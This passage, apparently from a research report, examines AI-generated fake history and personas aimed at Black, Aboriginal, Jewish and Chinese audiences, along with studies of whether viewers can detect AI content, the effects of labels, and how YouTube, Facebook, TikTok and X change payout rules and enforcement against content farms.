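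Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) describes videos of Black women screaming and pounding on the door of a "store under attack". The stereotype can spread even if nobody believes the women are real, so revealing that they are fake undoes only part of the damage.

### Outsiders posing as members

AI-generated personas have borrowed Aboriginal as well as Black American identities. "Jarren" is an AI-generated Aboriginal man who presents facts about Australian wildlife on social media accounts called Bush Legend. Guenzler (2026), in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'*, identifies their operator as Keagan Mason, a South African living in New Zealand. The accounts had close to 200,000 followers on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and many followers seemed to think Jarren was real.

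The objection to Jarren is that someone with no tie to Aboriginal people profits from looking like one of them, even though what Jarren tells viewers about animals may well be correct. Viewers may also trust Jarren more because they assume his family passed down knowledge of the land to him.

*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes an operation that used real faces on a larger scale. At least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts took videos of real influencers, some of them Canadian, added AI voices, and altered the influencers' lips to match scripts about the trade war between Canada and the United States. AI also wrote many of the scripts. Between 7 August and mid-November 2026, the network posted 3,201 videos, which got 22.1 million views, or about 6,900 each. Its operators are almost certainly outside North America. Canadian viewers see a fellow Canadian who seems to share their worries,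 and the influencer may not know that her face is in the video.

Similar AI-made content has appeared about Jewish history. In 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial, the museum on the site of the Nazi camp, protested against Facebook pages that posted AI-generated pictures of victims, some of whom had never existed. BBC reporters traced some of this spam to people in Pakistan seeking payments from Facebook. The deception matters more here because Holocaust deniers claim that the evidence is fake, and invented victims give them a real example to cite.

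Religious channels can be far larger than any of these. YouTube removed Imperio de Jesus ("Empire of Jesus"), which had over 5.8 million subscribers, after Kapwing included it in a report on AI slop, according to Digital Camera World's *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"*. An animated Bible scene doesn't mislead a believer the way a fake letter misleads a student of slavery, so a larger channel isn't necessarily more harmful. The makers aren't always outsiders, since the Pakistani man who posted fakes about British Muslims was a Muslim himself.

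### A majority's myths and an unwatched flood

The same methods work on a national majority. 经视直播's *5分钟就能用AI生成1条伪史视频 赛博伪史乱象该管管了* (2026), a television news report from Hubei, China, covers a wave of AI-made "pseudo-history" on several short-video platforms. In these videos, the divine ancestors of the Chinese came from the Moon, a mountain from Chinese myth once joined the Moon to the Earth, and Westerners are "sheep people". A reporter made one in under five minutes.

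Most of the videos were labelled as AI-made, yet many viewers said they believed and agreed with them. Experts told the programme that the videos reduce complicated history to a hidden truth, which makes viewers feel cleverer than other people and more inclined to believe the next video. The Fairfax story has the same appeal, but Black viewers in the United States have better reason to suspect that schools hid something, since schools often did. The programme gave no figures for how many people watched or believed the videos, so it shows only that such beliefs exist.

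Posting many cheap videos can also fail. Jonestown was a settlement in Guyana where 918 people, most of them Black Americans, died on 18 November 1978 at the direction of the preacher Jim Jones. From about 19 April 2026, YouTube channels began posting AI-made Shorts about that day. Cole Waterman, a crime reporter who contributes transcripts of FBI files to the online archive Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple, counted at least 143 versions by 31 May. About four more have appeared each day since he wrote his article for the archive.

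The videos get a few facts roughly right, but Jones is white in some and Black, Latino or Asian in others, usually with a moustache. Some guards wear Nazi regalia and have vampire fangs. The narration falsely claims that guards hunted down and killed people who fled into the jungle. None of the videos Waterman watched had an AI label.

Most of the videos got fewer than 100 views, often fewer than ten, and Waterman saw no advertisements. If they averaged 30 views, all 143 together got about 4,300, worth 34 cents at 8 cents per 1,000. The channels couldn't have collected even that, since most had a few dozen subscribers at best and many were only days old. The largest had 1,210 subscribers.

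It is unclear why people kept posting them. Operators who test many subjects may not have noticed that this one had failed, and the similar scripts suggest a shared template or tutorial. Waterman asked YouTube where the videos came from and whether they earned money, but had no reply by his deadline.

Jonestown is unusually well documented, so viewers can look it up. The few who commented on the Jonestown video pointed out its mistakes, and one asked the maker to take it down. The Solomon Fairfax video drew a much larger audience and a very different response. It is more exciting, which probably explains most of the difference in views, but viewers who wondered about Fairfax also had no reliable source to check.

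### Why small audiences are exposed

In 2018 Michael Golebiowski of Microsoft and danah boyd, who founded the research institute Data & Society, described "data voids", search terms that return few results or only poor ones, so that whoever publishes first can supply what people find. One type consists of new terms that manipulators make up and surround with their own material before spreading them.

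A search for Harriet Tubman leads to museums, encyclopaedias and photographs, but a name invented by a content farm has no earlier results, so a search for it leads back to the video or to copies of it. The content farm can cause this without trying. Brown's search for the Grim Reaper of Charleston turned up a second fabrication. Only someone who already knew what records a real avenger would have left could take the lack of other results as a warning.

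Brown and Greene disagree about who is at fault. Brown partly blames viewers who are unable or unwilling to do research. Greene, a historian whose newsletter competes with such accounts, writes that viewers have no way to check any of the content. Both overstate the case. Viewers can look for an archive, a court record or a historian's book, and finding none is a reason for doubt. But that takes longer than watching the video, and an ordinary search will reassure them. They would have to be sceptical before searching, which is a lot to ask of people who came to learn.

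AI text can also fill gaps in information about one person with facts about another. In 2024 the scholar Rebecca Moore drew attention to an AI-written article that had confused the preacher Jim Jones with the rapper Jim Jones. It described the rapper's girlfriend, Chrissy Lampkin, as the preacher's late wife, though she was eight years old when he died in 1978. Elsewhere it said she had survived the Jonestown massacre.

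Videos fill gaps in what schools teach about history. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, surveyed American high school seniors for its 2018 report *Teaching Hard History*, and only 8% identified slavery as the central cause of the Civil War. A viewer who doesn't know this can't judge from general knowledge whether a story set in 1850s Georgia is plausible. A title about "hidden history" will also sound reasonable to her, because her lessons left out so much of the real history.

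Small communities have few people paid to check AI-made content. Atlanta Black Star estimates that Black-owned media get roughly 1% of the $170 billion that American advertisers spend each year, although Black people make up about 14% of the population. The estimate comes from an appeal for donations and depends on what counts as Black media, but even double that share would be small. Human educators who could do some of the checking also compete with AI, as the title of 404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* suggests.

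A stranger can now use AI to imitate a community's accent, slang and faces for a few dollars, so its members may rely more on people they have met or on channels whose owners they know. That would protect established creators and make it harder for genuine newcomers to find an audience.

### Old forgeries and new tools

Fabricated accounts of Black history circulated long before AI. In 1836 Richard Hildreth, a white opponent of slavery, anonymously published a novel, *The Slave*, in the form of an enslaved man's memoirs. The "Willie Lynch letter", supposedly a slave owner's speech of 1712 on how to keep enslaved people divided, spread widely in the 1990s without recommendation systems or language models, and speakers still quote it. Historians consider it a modern forgery, partly because its vocabulary is far too recent. The letter spread because it seemed to explain something many readers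 recognised in their own lives.

Invented Black performers are not new either. A student essay on a University of Edinburgh blog discusses FN Meka, a virtual rapper with a Black persona whom Capitol Records dropped in 2022 after accusations of digital blackface. Such personas have since become cheaper to make and more numerous. Capitol needed a team and a contract, and critics could complain to one company. The makers of more than a hundred AI women in 34 countries needed no team or contract, and they can open another account after each removal.

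Invention also has a legitimate place in this history. Enslaved people left few written records of their own, so writers imagine what the documents omit. The scholar Saidiya Hartman, who calls her approach "critical fabulation", tells readers which parts she has imagined. Millions of people enjoyed Quentin Tarantino's film *Django Unchained* (2012) as a slave revenge fantasy. If A Liturgy of Fear were labeled as fiction, it would be little more than a crude horror channel, though its maker might lose much of the audience.

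Cheap AI tools can also help the communities themselves. A local historian who can't afford a narrator or an animator can now make a film about a box of letters. Checking the film against the sources is still slow because many sources exist only on paper.

There is less evidence of such work than of the fakes, partly because journalists write about scandals rather than careful videos with 4,000 views. Small creators also may not mention that they use AI when their audience associates it with fraud. Rusnok's Czech history channel is one example of such work, but it has earned nothing so far.

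### What viewers go on believing

These cases provide plenty of evidence that people believed the material when they saw it. Commenters accepted Solomon Fairfax, The Shade Room's followers asked for the missing news, and Chinese viewers agreed that their ancestors came from the Moon. But only a small minority of viewers comment, and some people play along with stories they don't believe. None of the investigators asked viewers a month later what they remembered.

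Older research on history films gives some idea of the possible effects. In an experiment published in 2009 by Andrew Butler and colleagues, students read accurate history texts and watched film clips, some of which contained errors. A week later, they took a test on the texts. When a clip had agreed with the text, students remembered the facts better than those who hadn't seen it. When it had contradicted the text, they often gave the film's false version and attributed it to the text. Warning students about the specific error beforehand greatly reduced the problem.

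The results probably understate the risk for someone who watches the Fairfax video, because the students had read an accurate account and the viewer has none to compare the video with. A useful warning would have to name Fairfax himself. On the other hand, the students knew they would be tested, and the viewer may forget the video by the next morning. She may also see more videos like it, and decades of experiments have found that repetition makes a false statement seem truer.

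Brown fears that people who learn how much of this history is invented will begin to doubt the real history as well. A viewer who discovers that Daniel King never existed has some reason to doubt accounts of Thomas Fuller, who was real but whose feats sound no more likely.

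## Can viewers recognise AI-made content, and does knowing change what they watch?

A human educator loses little to a fake that viewers recognise and skip. The harm therefore depends on whether viewers can tell that content is AI-made, whether they mind, and whether they watch less of it once they know. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people can tell, but very few on whether knowing changes what they watch.

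### Telling AI work from human work

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested viewers under conditions fairly close to an ordinary feed. They showed 973 American adults 18 short, silent clips each on everyday subjects. Half were made with the AI tools Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and half were ordinary footage. Participants classified 62.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who knew the answer for a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would get the same score on average.

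Results in other studies vary mainly with the material. In *DF26* (2026), student volunteers judged the newest fake videos alongside fakes from two older collections. They caught 70% to 75% of the older fakes but barely half of the new ones, which came from better generators. They did about equally well on the real videos in all three sets. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people did far better, but the portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, which newer tools have replaced. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people scored 54% on images chosen to be difficult.

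*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reported middling results for crisis footage. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) compared three ways of making clips. Viewers recognised 79% of clips animated from a still picture as AI-made, but only 43% of those generated from a written description.

AI-written text is even harder to recognise. The 1,054 participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) could not tell AI-written news from human-written news. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers mostly assumed that a person had written the posts. Practice may help. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which people who used language models for writing every day were good at spotting AI text.

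| Material | Who judged | AI-made items recognised | Human-made items recognised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday video clips | 973 US adults | 61.5% | 63.5% | Xue and colleagues |
| Film, history and nature clips | 87 people | 57% | 64% | Sarfraz and colleagues |
| Newest fake videos | About 118 students | 52.6% | 73–76% | *DF26* |
| Crisis footage | Reviewers, three per video | 60.3% | 71.9% | *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* |
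| Portrait photographs | 1,667 people | 85% | 86% | *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* |
| LinkedIn posts | Readers, 856 judgements | 43.0% | 67.3% | *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* |

The last column of percentages matters as much to a human educator as the one before it. Participants in the American experiment mistook more than a third of the human-made clips for AI. If viewers made the same mistakes in a feed that was 21% AI, the share Kapwing saw on its new account, then out of every 100 videos they would suspect 13 of the 21 AI ones and 29 of the 79 human ones. More than two thirds of the videos they suspected would be made by people. Real viewers are probably less suspicious, because nobody has told them to look for AI, in which case they also catch fewer AI videos.

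People are also poor judges of their own skill. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the worst-scoring quarter of participants expected to get 59% right but got 45%. Overconfident participants leaned towards calling clips human-made and said they were more likely to share clips with family or friends. This is only a correlation, but it is a concern for diaspora communities that share clips in group chats.

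### A community judging its own history

None of these experiments asked members of a small community to judge videos about their own past, and there are reasons to expect them to do both better and worse than a general sample. The test videos were silent, but a content farm's history video is mostly narration, so a viewer at home can also judge the accent, the names and the hymns. Knowledge of the field also seems to help. In *Can Humans Tell?*, people who said they were familiar with fake news judged sources more accurately.

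Historical footage, however, may be unusually easy to fake. Sarfraz and colleagues tested real clips that software had extended beyond the edges of the frame, and participants spotted 61% of the altered nature clips but only 32% of the historical ones. The study used just two such clips per topic, so one very convincing fake could explain much of the gap. Age also matters. In the portrait experiment, people in their fifties scored 72% and people in their sixties 66%. On one channel in the Virelox network, 80% of the audience was over 55.

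A bigger problem is that all these tests measure whether people can tell who or what made the pictures, so someone could score 100% on every test in the table and still believe Solomon Fairfax was real. Because nobody filmed Charleston in the 1850s, any moving image of him has to be a reconstruction, and recognising it as AI-made doesn't tell a viewer whether he lived. An honest educator might use the same software to illustrate the true story of Thomas Fuller, while a false script read aloud by a hired actor would correctly pass as human-made.

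### What people dislike about slop

Reddit users who complain about AI slop mention how it looks more often than whether it is true. Li and Banks searched six Reddit forums for the phrase "AI slop" in posts and comments from January 2023 to October 2025. Li read the 516 results, noted the ideas in each, and grouped those ideas into themes, which Banks then checked. A post could fall under several themes.

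People mentioned defects in the material itself in 305 posts and comments. Of these, 108 mentioned visual faults such as fused bodies, and 92 mentioned cruelty or other moral offences, often against cartoon animals. Only 39 mentioned falsehoods. Another 110 blamed platforms for pushing the material, and 103 described some kind of resistance. Eighty described what the poster got out of the material, mostly enjoyment, sometimes as a guilty pleasure.

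One poster complained that AI had made it "basically impossible to find decent content with ACTUAL history." But a Fairfax video with convincing faces and a coherent plot would avoid the objections to faulty pictures and muddled stories, and Li and Banks think those objections may fade as the tools improve. A smaller group of 35 rejected the material just because a machine had made it, the only objection that better pictures wouldn't remove.

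### What a label changes

Viewers who notice a label don't have to recognise AI-made content themselves. In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labelling a post with an AI image lowered belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. That would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile. Stated willingness to share fell less, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

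People can be persuaded by content even when they know AI made it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written political messages moved readers' views by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Almost 95% of those who saw an AI label believed it, but the label made no detectable difference to the persuasion. This may not hold for stories about the past, because readers can judge a policy argument whoever wrote it but have to take a story about an unknown man on trust. For video, *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* found that a label made clips seem less authentic but did not directly change trust or willingness to share.

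Labelling AI content can make viewers' beliefs less accurate. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026) reviews studies in which labels reduced belief in true claims that came with AI material, and raised belief in misleading AI material that carried no label. The second effect would apply to many videos, because platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that the researchers identified on subjects such as war and elections. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

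An educator who openly uses AI illustrations may also lose some of her audience's trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, even when disclosure was compulsory.

There is much less evidence on viewing itself. *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) used records from a large video platform that had introduced a disclosure policy, and compared categories with a lot of AI material to categories with little. Plays and likes for AI videos generally fell after the policy, but labelled AI videos drew more engagement than unlabelled ones. The findings are preliminary, and creators who label their work may simply make better videos.

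Curiosity may contribute too. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) reports a Swiss experiment in which readers who learnt that AI had helped write an article became more willing to finish it, but no more willing to read such articles in future.

### When a creator admits to using AI

Creators decide whether to disclose partly by what it costs them. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a platform that requires disclosure, and a creator who can work by hand, use AI and say so, or use AI and hide it. The creator's profit in each case is:

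- by hand: (1 − r) − c
- with AI, disclosed: (1 − r) × f × v − δc
- with AI, hidden: (1 − r) × [β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

The platform keeps a share r of the revenue. Handmade work has quality 1 and costs c, while AI work has quality v and costs a fraction δ of that. Viewers who see an AI label value the work at a fraction f of its quality, and f varies by subject. The platform catches hidden AI use with probability β. A creator who is caught pays a penalty p, and viewers mark the work down by a further factor k.

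The table uses settings from the paper (r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6, k = 0.8) and assumes that AI work is as good as handmade work (v = 1) at a fifth of the cost (δ = 0.2).

| Viewers' acceptance of AI (f) | By hand | AI, disclosed | AI, hidden, no penalty | AI, hidden, penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | **0.53** | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | **0.35** | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | **0.20** | −0.03 | **0.21** | 0.00 |

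When viewers accept AI, creators disclose its use even without a penalty for hiding it. When acceptance is 0.5, creators hide it unless there is a penalty. When acceptance is 0.1, which is probably closer to how people feel about family history, hiding AI use does slightly better than working by hand if there is no penalty, but much worse if there is one. A strict penalty would help human educators most in subjects where viewers care about authenticity.

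In Wu and colleagues' model, though, the platform sets the penalty and earns a share of engagement. Its most profitable penalty starts high, falls as AI work improves, and ends at zero. The platform profits from requiring disclosure only when the quality of AI work and the savings from using AI are both moderate. Creators as a group always earn less under the requirement.

The model is not based on data, and it describes content farms poorly. Like Zou and Xu's simulation, it counts a gripping falsehood as good work. It assumes each creator makes one item, but a farm that loses a channel can open another, so any penalty is smaller in practice. It also assumes that creators can clear handmade work for free when it is falsely accused of being AI-made. Finally, it assumes a label can only lower a video's value, which is hard to reconcile with the platform records in which labelled AI videos did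 better.

### A warning from a trusted newspaper

Viewers who can't tell good content from bad might turn to a source they already trust, which would be one way to avoid the adverse selection that Akerlof described for used cars. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this with Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper.

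In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took a quiz with three pairs of pictures. Half had to identify the AI-made pictures. The other half saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to say which countries they showed. Participants in the AI quiz got 28% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers (left, right, both or none).

The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations and slightly lowered trust in every outlet, including Süddeutsche Zeitung. Yet people who took it visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more over the next three days. After five months, their subscription retention rate was 1.1 percentage points higher, which means about a third fewer cancellations.

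Campante and colleagues explain this by assuming that readers want accurate information and that AI fakes make every source less reliable, but affect trustworthy sources less than others. A trusted newspaper can then gain readers even while they trust it a little less, because the alternatives have lost more reliability.

The effects are real but small. The researchers could follow the subscriptions of about 6,000 people, so the extra retention amounts to roughly 35 subscribers. The increase in visits faded within a couple of weeks. Willingness to pay did not change, and a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining difference in concern or trust.

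A small educator should expect a smaller gain. Participants already gave Süddeutsche Zeitung 2.9 out of 3 for trust, and only its heavy readers visited more. Most people who come across a history channel in a feed are light viewers at best. The educator's regular viewers might respond, but among the 228 paying members in the earlier example, raising retention by 1.1 percentage points would keep only two or three, worth about $9 a month after YouTube's cut. The same effect was worth an estimated €456,000 a year to the newspaper, which had 285,000 online subscribers.

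The trial suggests that warning loyal viewers about fakes needn't drive them away, as an educator might reasonably fear. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) describes a second trial with the same newspaper, in which some of its 150,000 subscribers received an article on spotting deepfake videos. This is closer to what a history channel could do.

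### What people say and what they play

People say they mind AI content when asked about it in general. EMARKETER's *YouTube's automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust* quotes a survey in which 49% of American adults said they would use social platforms less, or stop, if AI content increased in their feeds. Studies of actual behaviour show a milder reaction. On the Chinese app that Shi and colleagues studied, viewers left AI videos early somewhat more often than human-made ones, but many stayed. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports that posts with more AI writing drew more reactions and comments than other posts by the same author.

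The survey answers can still be sincere. Respondents are asked about AI content as a category, but in a feed they see one video at a time, usually without being told whether it is AI-made. If they can identify AI content with only about 60% accuracy, they would watch a lot of it even if they were determined to avoid it. Some of the Reddit posters had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times or erased a decade of viewing history, and still got slop.

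So a high view count is weak evidence that anyone believed a video or was glad to have seen it. The platform chose to show it, and autoplay may have started it. YouTube counts a view of a Short as soon as it begins to play. Some likes and comments may come from bots, as several posters suspected, and comments that complain about a video also count as engagement. Watch time is better evidence of interest, but it can include hours when the viewer is asleep, as with Adavia Davis's six-hour documentaries, which are meant for people to fall asleep to.

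Viewers who search for a channel by name, return to it unprompted or pay for a membership have chosen it themselves rather than accepting what a feed offered. Outsiders can see almost none of this behaviour. Public pages show how often a video has played, so we can't tell from the Fairfax video's million views how many people believed in him, or how many would have preferred a true story if the feed had offered one.

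## Have changes to payout rules removed the incentive?

Even when viewers can't spot false videos, a platform can make them less profitable by refusing to pay the people who make them. YouTube has changed its payout rules three times since July 2025, and Facebook and X have changed theirs too. A new rule deters a content farm only if the farm expects to lose more than it earns by breaking the rule. That depends on the rule's wording, how often the platform catches farms, and how cheaply they can start again.

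### YouTube's three changes

On 15 July 2025, YouTube renamed its policy on "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and specified that this included mass-produced videos. It called the update minor and said it had never let such videos earn money. Digiday's *YouTube’s AI slop crackdown has creators concerned, marketers cheering* describes a mixed reception, with many creators unsure whether videos made with AI could still earn anything. YouTube said they could, as long as they were not mass-produced spam, according to PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes*.

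The new name was confusing because a video could be entirely false and still not count as inauthentic. In June 2026 YouTube still used the term for "mass-produced or repetitive content", and a channel passed if the average viewer could clearly tell its videos apart. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, later said the term had not been very useful to creators, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*.

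In July 2026 YouTube replaced it with three kinds of material that cannot earn money.

| Barred kind | Some of YouTube's examples | Does it cover an invented slave avenger? |
|---|---|---|
| Generic or repetitive | Characters who meet the same situation and the same outcome in video after video; AI material made from generic templates | Yes, if the channel keeps repeating the plot |
| Unsatisfying or off-putting | Animals in exaggerated peril; unrelated AI clips joined together to shock; realistic pictures of a celebrity death that never happened | Possibly, as a misleading narrative |
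| AI personas on sensitive subjects | An AI "doctor"; AI podcast hosts with investment tips; AI personas who interpret laws | Almost certainly not |

Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) quoted a YouTube spokesperson as saying "This is not a new policy". TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) reported that the guidance took effect on 16 July and did not ban AI videos. Halprin said AI lets people make more good videos as well as more bad ones, and that YouTube wants to keep "content farming" out of its partner programme. The rule also applies to repetitive channels that don't use AI.

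Outsiders can't check whether the rules really stayed the same, but the published text changed. The June version did not mention AI personas or distressing videos, and it listed misleading material as a fault only in videos for children. Both versions say that people should make videos for viewers' enjoyment or education and not only to get views. That sentence is broad enough to cover almost anything, so reviewers may have been using it against videos about fake celebrity deaths all along.

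The third change concerned music. On 4 December, Diab announced that YouTube was excluding tracks made entirely by AI from subscription payouts (*How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, 2026). These tracks still earn advertising money, according to Constantin (*YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*, 2026). Songs whose makers used AI only as an aid keep both kinds of income (Boles, *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*, 2026). Hutchinson expects arguments about where YouTube draws the line between AI-made and AI-assisted songs (*YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, 2026).

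Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* offered an explanation in August for why YouTube lagged behind music services. Spotify pays artists from a shared pool, so every stream of an AI song reduces what other artists earn. YouTube mostly sells advertising, which brings in money from any content that holds people's attention. The December change fits this account, because YouTube acted on the part of its business that works most like Spotify's.

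YouTube Shorts also pays from a pool, however, and AI-made Shorts can still draw on it. If they took a fifth of the paid views, excluding them would raise everyone else's rate by a quarter. The difference between music and Shorts may be due to who was complaining. Sony, Universal and Warner are backing the voice-clone detector that YouTube announced alongside the music change, and Hutchinson notes that YouTube needs to stay on good terms with the music industry. People who make history videos have no organisation of that size representing them.

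### Testing the rules on invented history

Liturgy of Fear, the channel that seems to have invented Solomon Fairfax, repeats one plot in which an enslaved man kills nine masters or overseers. A reviewer could stop its payments for this repetition, but the operator could avoid that at no cost by asking the language model for more varied plots.

The July 2026 wording also bars "deceptive or misleading imagery or narratives", which is the closest YouTube comes to a payment rule against invented history. Its examples are a celebrity's death and a natural disaster, which a reviewer can check in seconds, whereas checking the story of Solomon Fairfax takes a historian's knowledge.

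YouTube's reviewers are unlikely to have time to check every upload. Tubefilter reports that people upload more than 20 million videos a day. At one minute each, checking them all would take over 40,000 people working eight-hour shifts. YouTube says its reviewers can't check every video and may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and its titles and descriptions.

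YouTube's payout rules let creators earn money from videos that use AI "to visualize a unique character and narrative you invented". This wording protects animators and novelists, but it also describes the Fairfax video. The payout rules don't require the maker to tell viewers that the character is invented.

The written rule on AI personas applies to synthetic experts who advise on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics. Net Influencer's account of Halprin's interview omits politics, the subject that matters most to diaspora news. An AI newsreader who reports a fake attack on a Ukrainian port is not obviously giving advice, so the rule may not apply. Hired actors, like those in the Virelox network, are not AI personas. Vizard, an AI video company, reports that some video makers now hire people on Fiverr and Upwork to read scripts on camera.

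One rule could even treat real documents worse than fake ones. Channels can't earn money if they consist only of readings of text their makers did not write. Someone who reads out the letters of enslaved people without comment could therefore lose payments, while someone who reads out letters invented by a language model might not. The person reading real letters can fix this by adding commentary, if they know about the rule.

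### Facebook, TikTok and X

Facebook's main change was a penalty for copying. In July 2025 its owner, Meta, announced that accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's videos, photographs or text would lose access to payments for a time, and that Facebook would show all their posts to fewer people. Meta also said it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam-like behaviour in the first half of that year. The copying rule mainly affects the older kind of farm that reposts clips, because a farm that generates a new picture for every post isn't reusing anyone's work.

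TikTok already counted originality in its pay formula and required labels on realistic AI material. In November 2025 it added a setting that lets people see less AI-made video, and said it had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos. The setting can reduce a content farm's views, but only among viewers who turn it on and only for videos that TikTok has recognised as AI-made.

X has come closest to linking payouts to accuracy. In March 2026, days into the war in Iran, it announced that anyone who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it would lose revenue sharing for 90 days, and permanently after a repeat offence. Its current scheme relies partly on Community Notes to decide which posts earn nothing, and a note appears only when people who usually disagree rate it helpful. A false post about a Nigerian state governor may never attract enough of these raters, although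 one about an American senator can do so within hours.

### What each penalty costs a farm

News reports often treat removal and demonetisation as the same thing. Removal takes a channel offline, while demonetisation stops payments but leaves the videos up. A platform can also rank a channel lower so fewer people see it. Halprin said the July rules cover only who may earn money, while YouTube's Community Guidelines cover what may stay on the site.

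Suppose a farm's channel gets 300,000 views a month at $3 per 1,000, earns another $200 a month by selling e-books, and spends $150 on thirty videos.

| Penalty (illustrative) | Monthly views | Advertising | E-books | Profit after $150 of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | $900 | $200 | $950 |
| Lower ranking that halves views | 150,000 | $450 | $100 | $400 |
| Demonetisation | 300,000 | $0 | $200 | $50 |
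| Removal | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0, if the farm stops making videos |

For this farm, demonetisation is almost as bad as removal, but it would matter far less to makers who live on subscriptions sold elsewhere. YouTube could earn more from a demonetised channel than from one it pays, because it need not share advertising money with channels outside the partner programme.

An operator who loses a channel can open another. YouTube forbids this and may close all of an offender's channels, but it has to recognise the offender first. Suppose a replacement costs $1,000, either to make unpaid videos until the channel qualifies for payouts or to buy an account that already qualifies. If YouTube closes each channel with probability p every month, a channel lasts 1/p months on average and, at $950 a month, makes $950/p in profit. The operator breaks even when that profit equals the cost of the replacement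 plus any earnings YouTube withholds.

| Advertising income withheld at closure | Break-even monthly risk, $1,000 replacement | Break-even monthly risk, $2,000 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 48% |
| The last month's | 50% | 33% |
| The last three months' | 33% | 23% |

If YouTube did not withhold earnings, it would have to close nearly all of this farm's channels every month to make the farm unprofitable. If it took back three months of income, it would need to close only a third of them each month. YouTube's rules allow it to withhold earnings linked to violations and to delay payment by up to 90 days while it investigates, but it does not publish how often it does either. The entry requirements that double in February 2027 will also make replacement channels more expensive, though honest newcomers will have to meet them too.

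Caleb Chan of Virelox wrote that he had lost 95% of his channels in January. He may have exaggerated, but if he didn't, even a purge on that scale did not put him out of business.

### How often does YouTube catch them?

In the best-known purge, in January 2026, YouTube terminated 16 channels with 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, Constantin reported in June. If all 16 were among Kapwing's 278 AI slop channels, YouTube removed 6% of them in about three months, or roughly 2% a month. The 16 channels' total views equal about 34 minutes of Shorts viewing at the rate YouTube reported in August.

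Smaller samples also suggest a low risk of closure, far below the break-even points in the table. DFRLab found 23 of its 26 war channels still active, and only about a tenth of the Brazilian slavery channels disappeared. But these samples make the risk look lower than it is, because they leave out any channels that YouTube closed before investigators could find them.

Publicity seems to sharply raise a content farm's risk of enforcement. In September 2026 YouTube acted against accounts that Semafor had named earlier that week. But in a niche that no reporters cover, a farm can run for a long time before anyone outside the community hears of it.

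Google also has a system that works without tip-offs, which Mathur, Liu and colleagues describe in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*. It finds groups of channels that seem to be run by one operator or script. One part links accounts through technical traces and the timing of their activity. Another looks for templated AI production, using the words in titles and descriptions, the pace of uploads and the time between opening a channel and posting the first video. A language model summarises the evidence and then judges the channel. Confident verdicts lead directly to enforcement, while doubtful ones go to human reviewers.

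This system should detect channels that open on the same day, as five did in the study by Neylan and colleagues. It also makes a farm's habit of spreading one story over several channels less effective, because the whole group can disappear at once.

In an abstract published under the same title, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that the system terminated 130,000 channels on "a major Online Video Platform" in six months. The channels belonged to 50,000 groups, an average of 2.6 per group. Outlook Respawn's *Google AI spam system terminated 130k channels in six months* notes that Google has not confirmed that the platform is YouTube. Louderback, in *THE SLOP PURGE HAS ARRIVED*, a newsletter on the creator business, is almost certain that it is. If so, the system closed about one in 800 of the 106 million channels that Eggleston and colleagues counted.

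The system's accuracy varies with the material. In tests, it caught 83% of the offending stories read by a synthetic voice, and 95% of those it flagged were violations. It caught 68% of sexual AI material, and 28% of the computer-generated shock and gore it approved should have been rejected. Mathur and colleagues had few labelled examples from newer generators such as Sora and Kling, so it may do worse on those. They target impersonation, gore and scams, mainly by coordinated groups rather than in isolated uploads, so a single channel of invented slave narratives could go undetected.

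### Brazil's fake doctors

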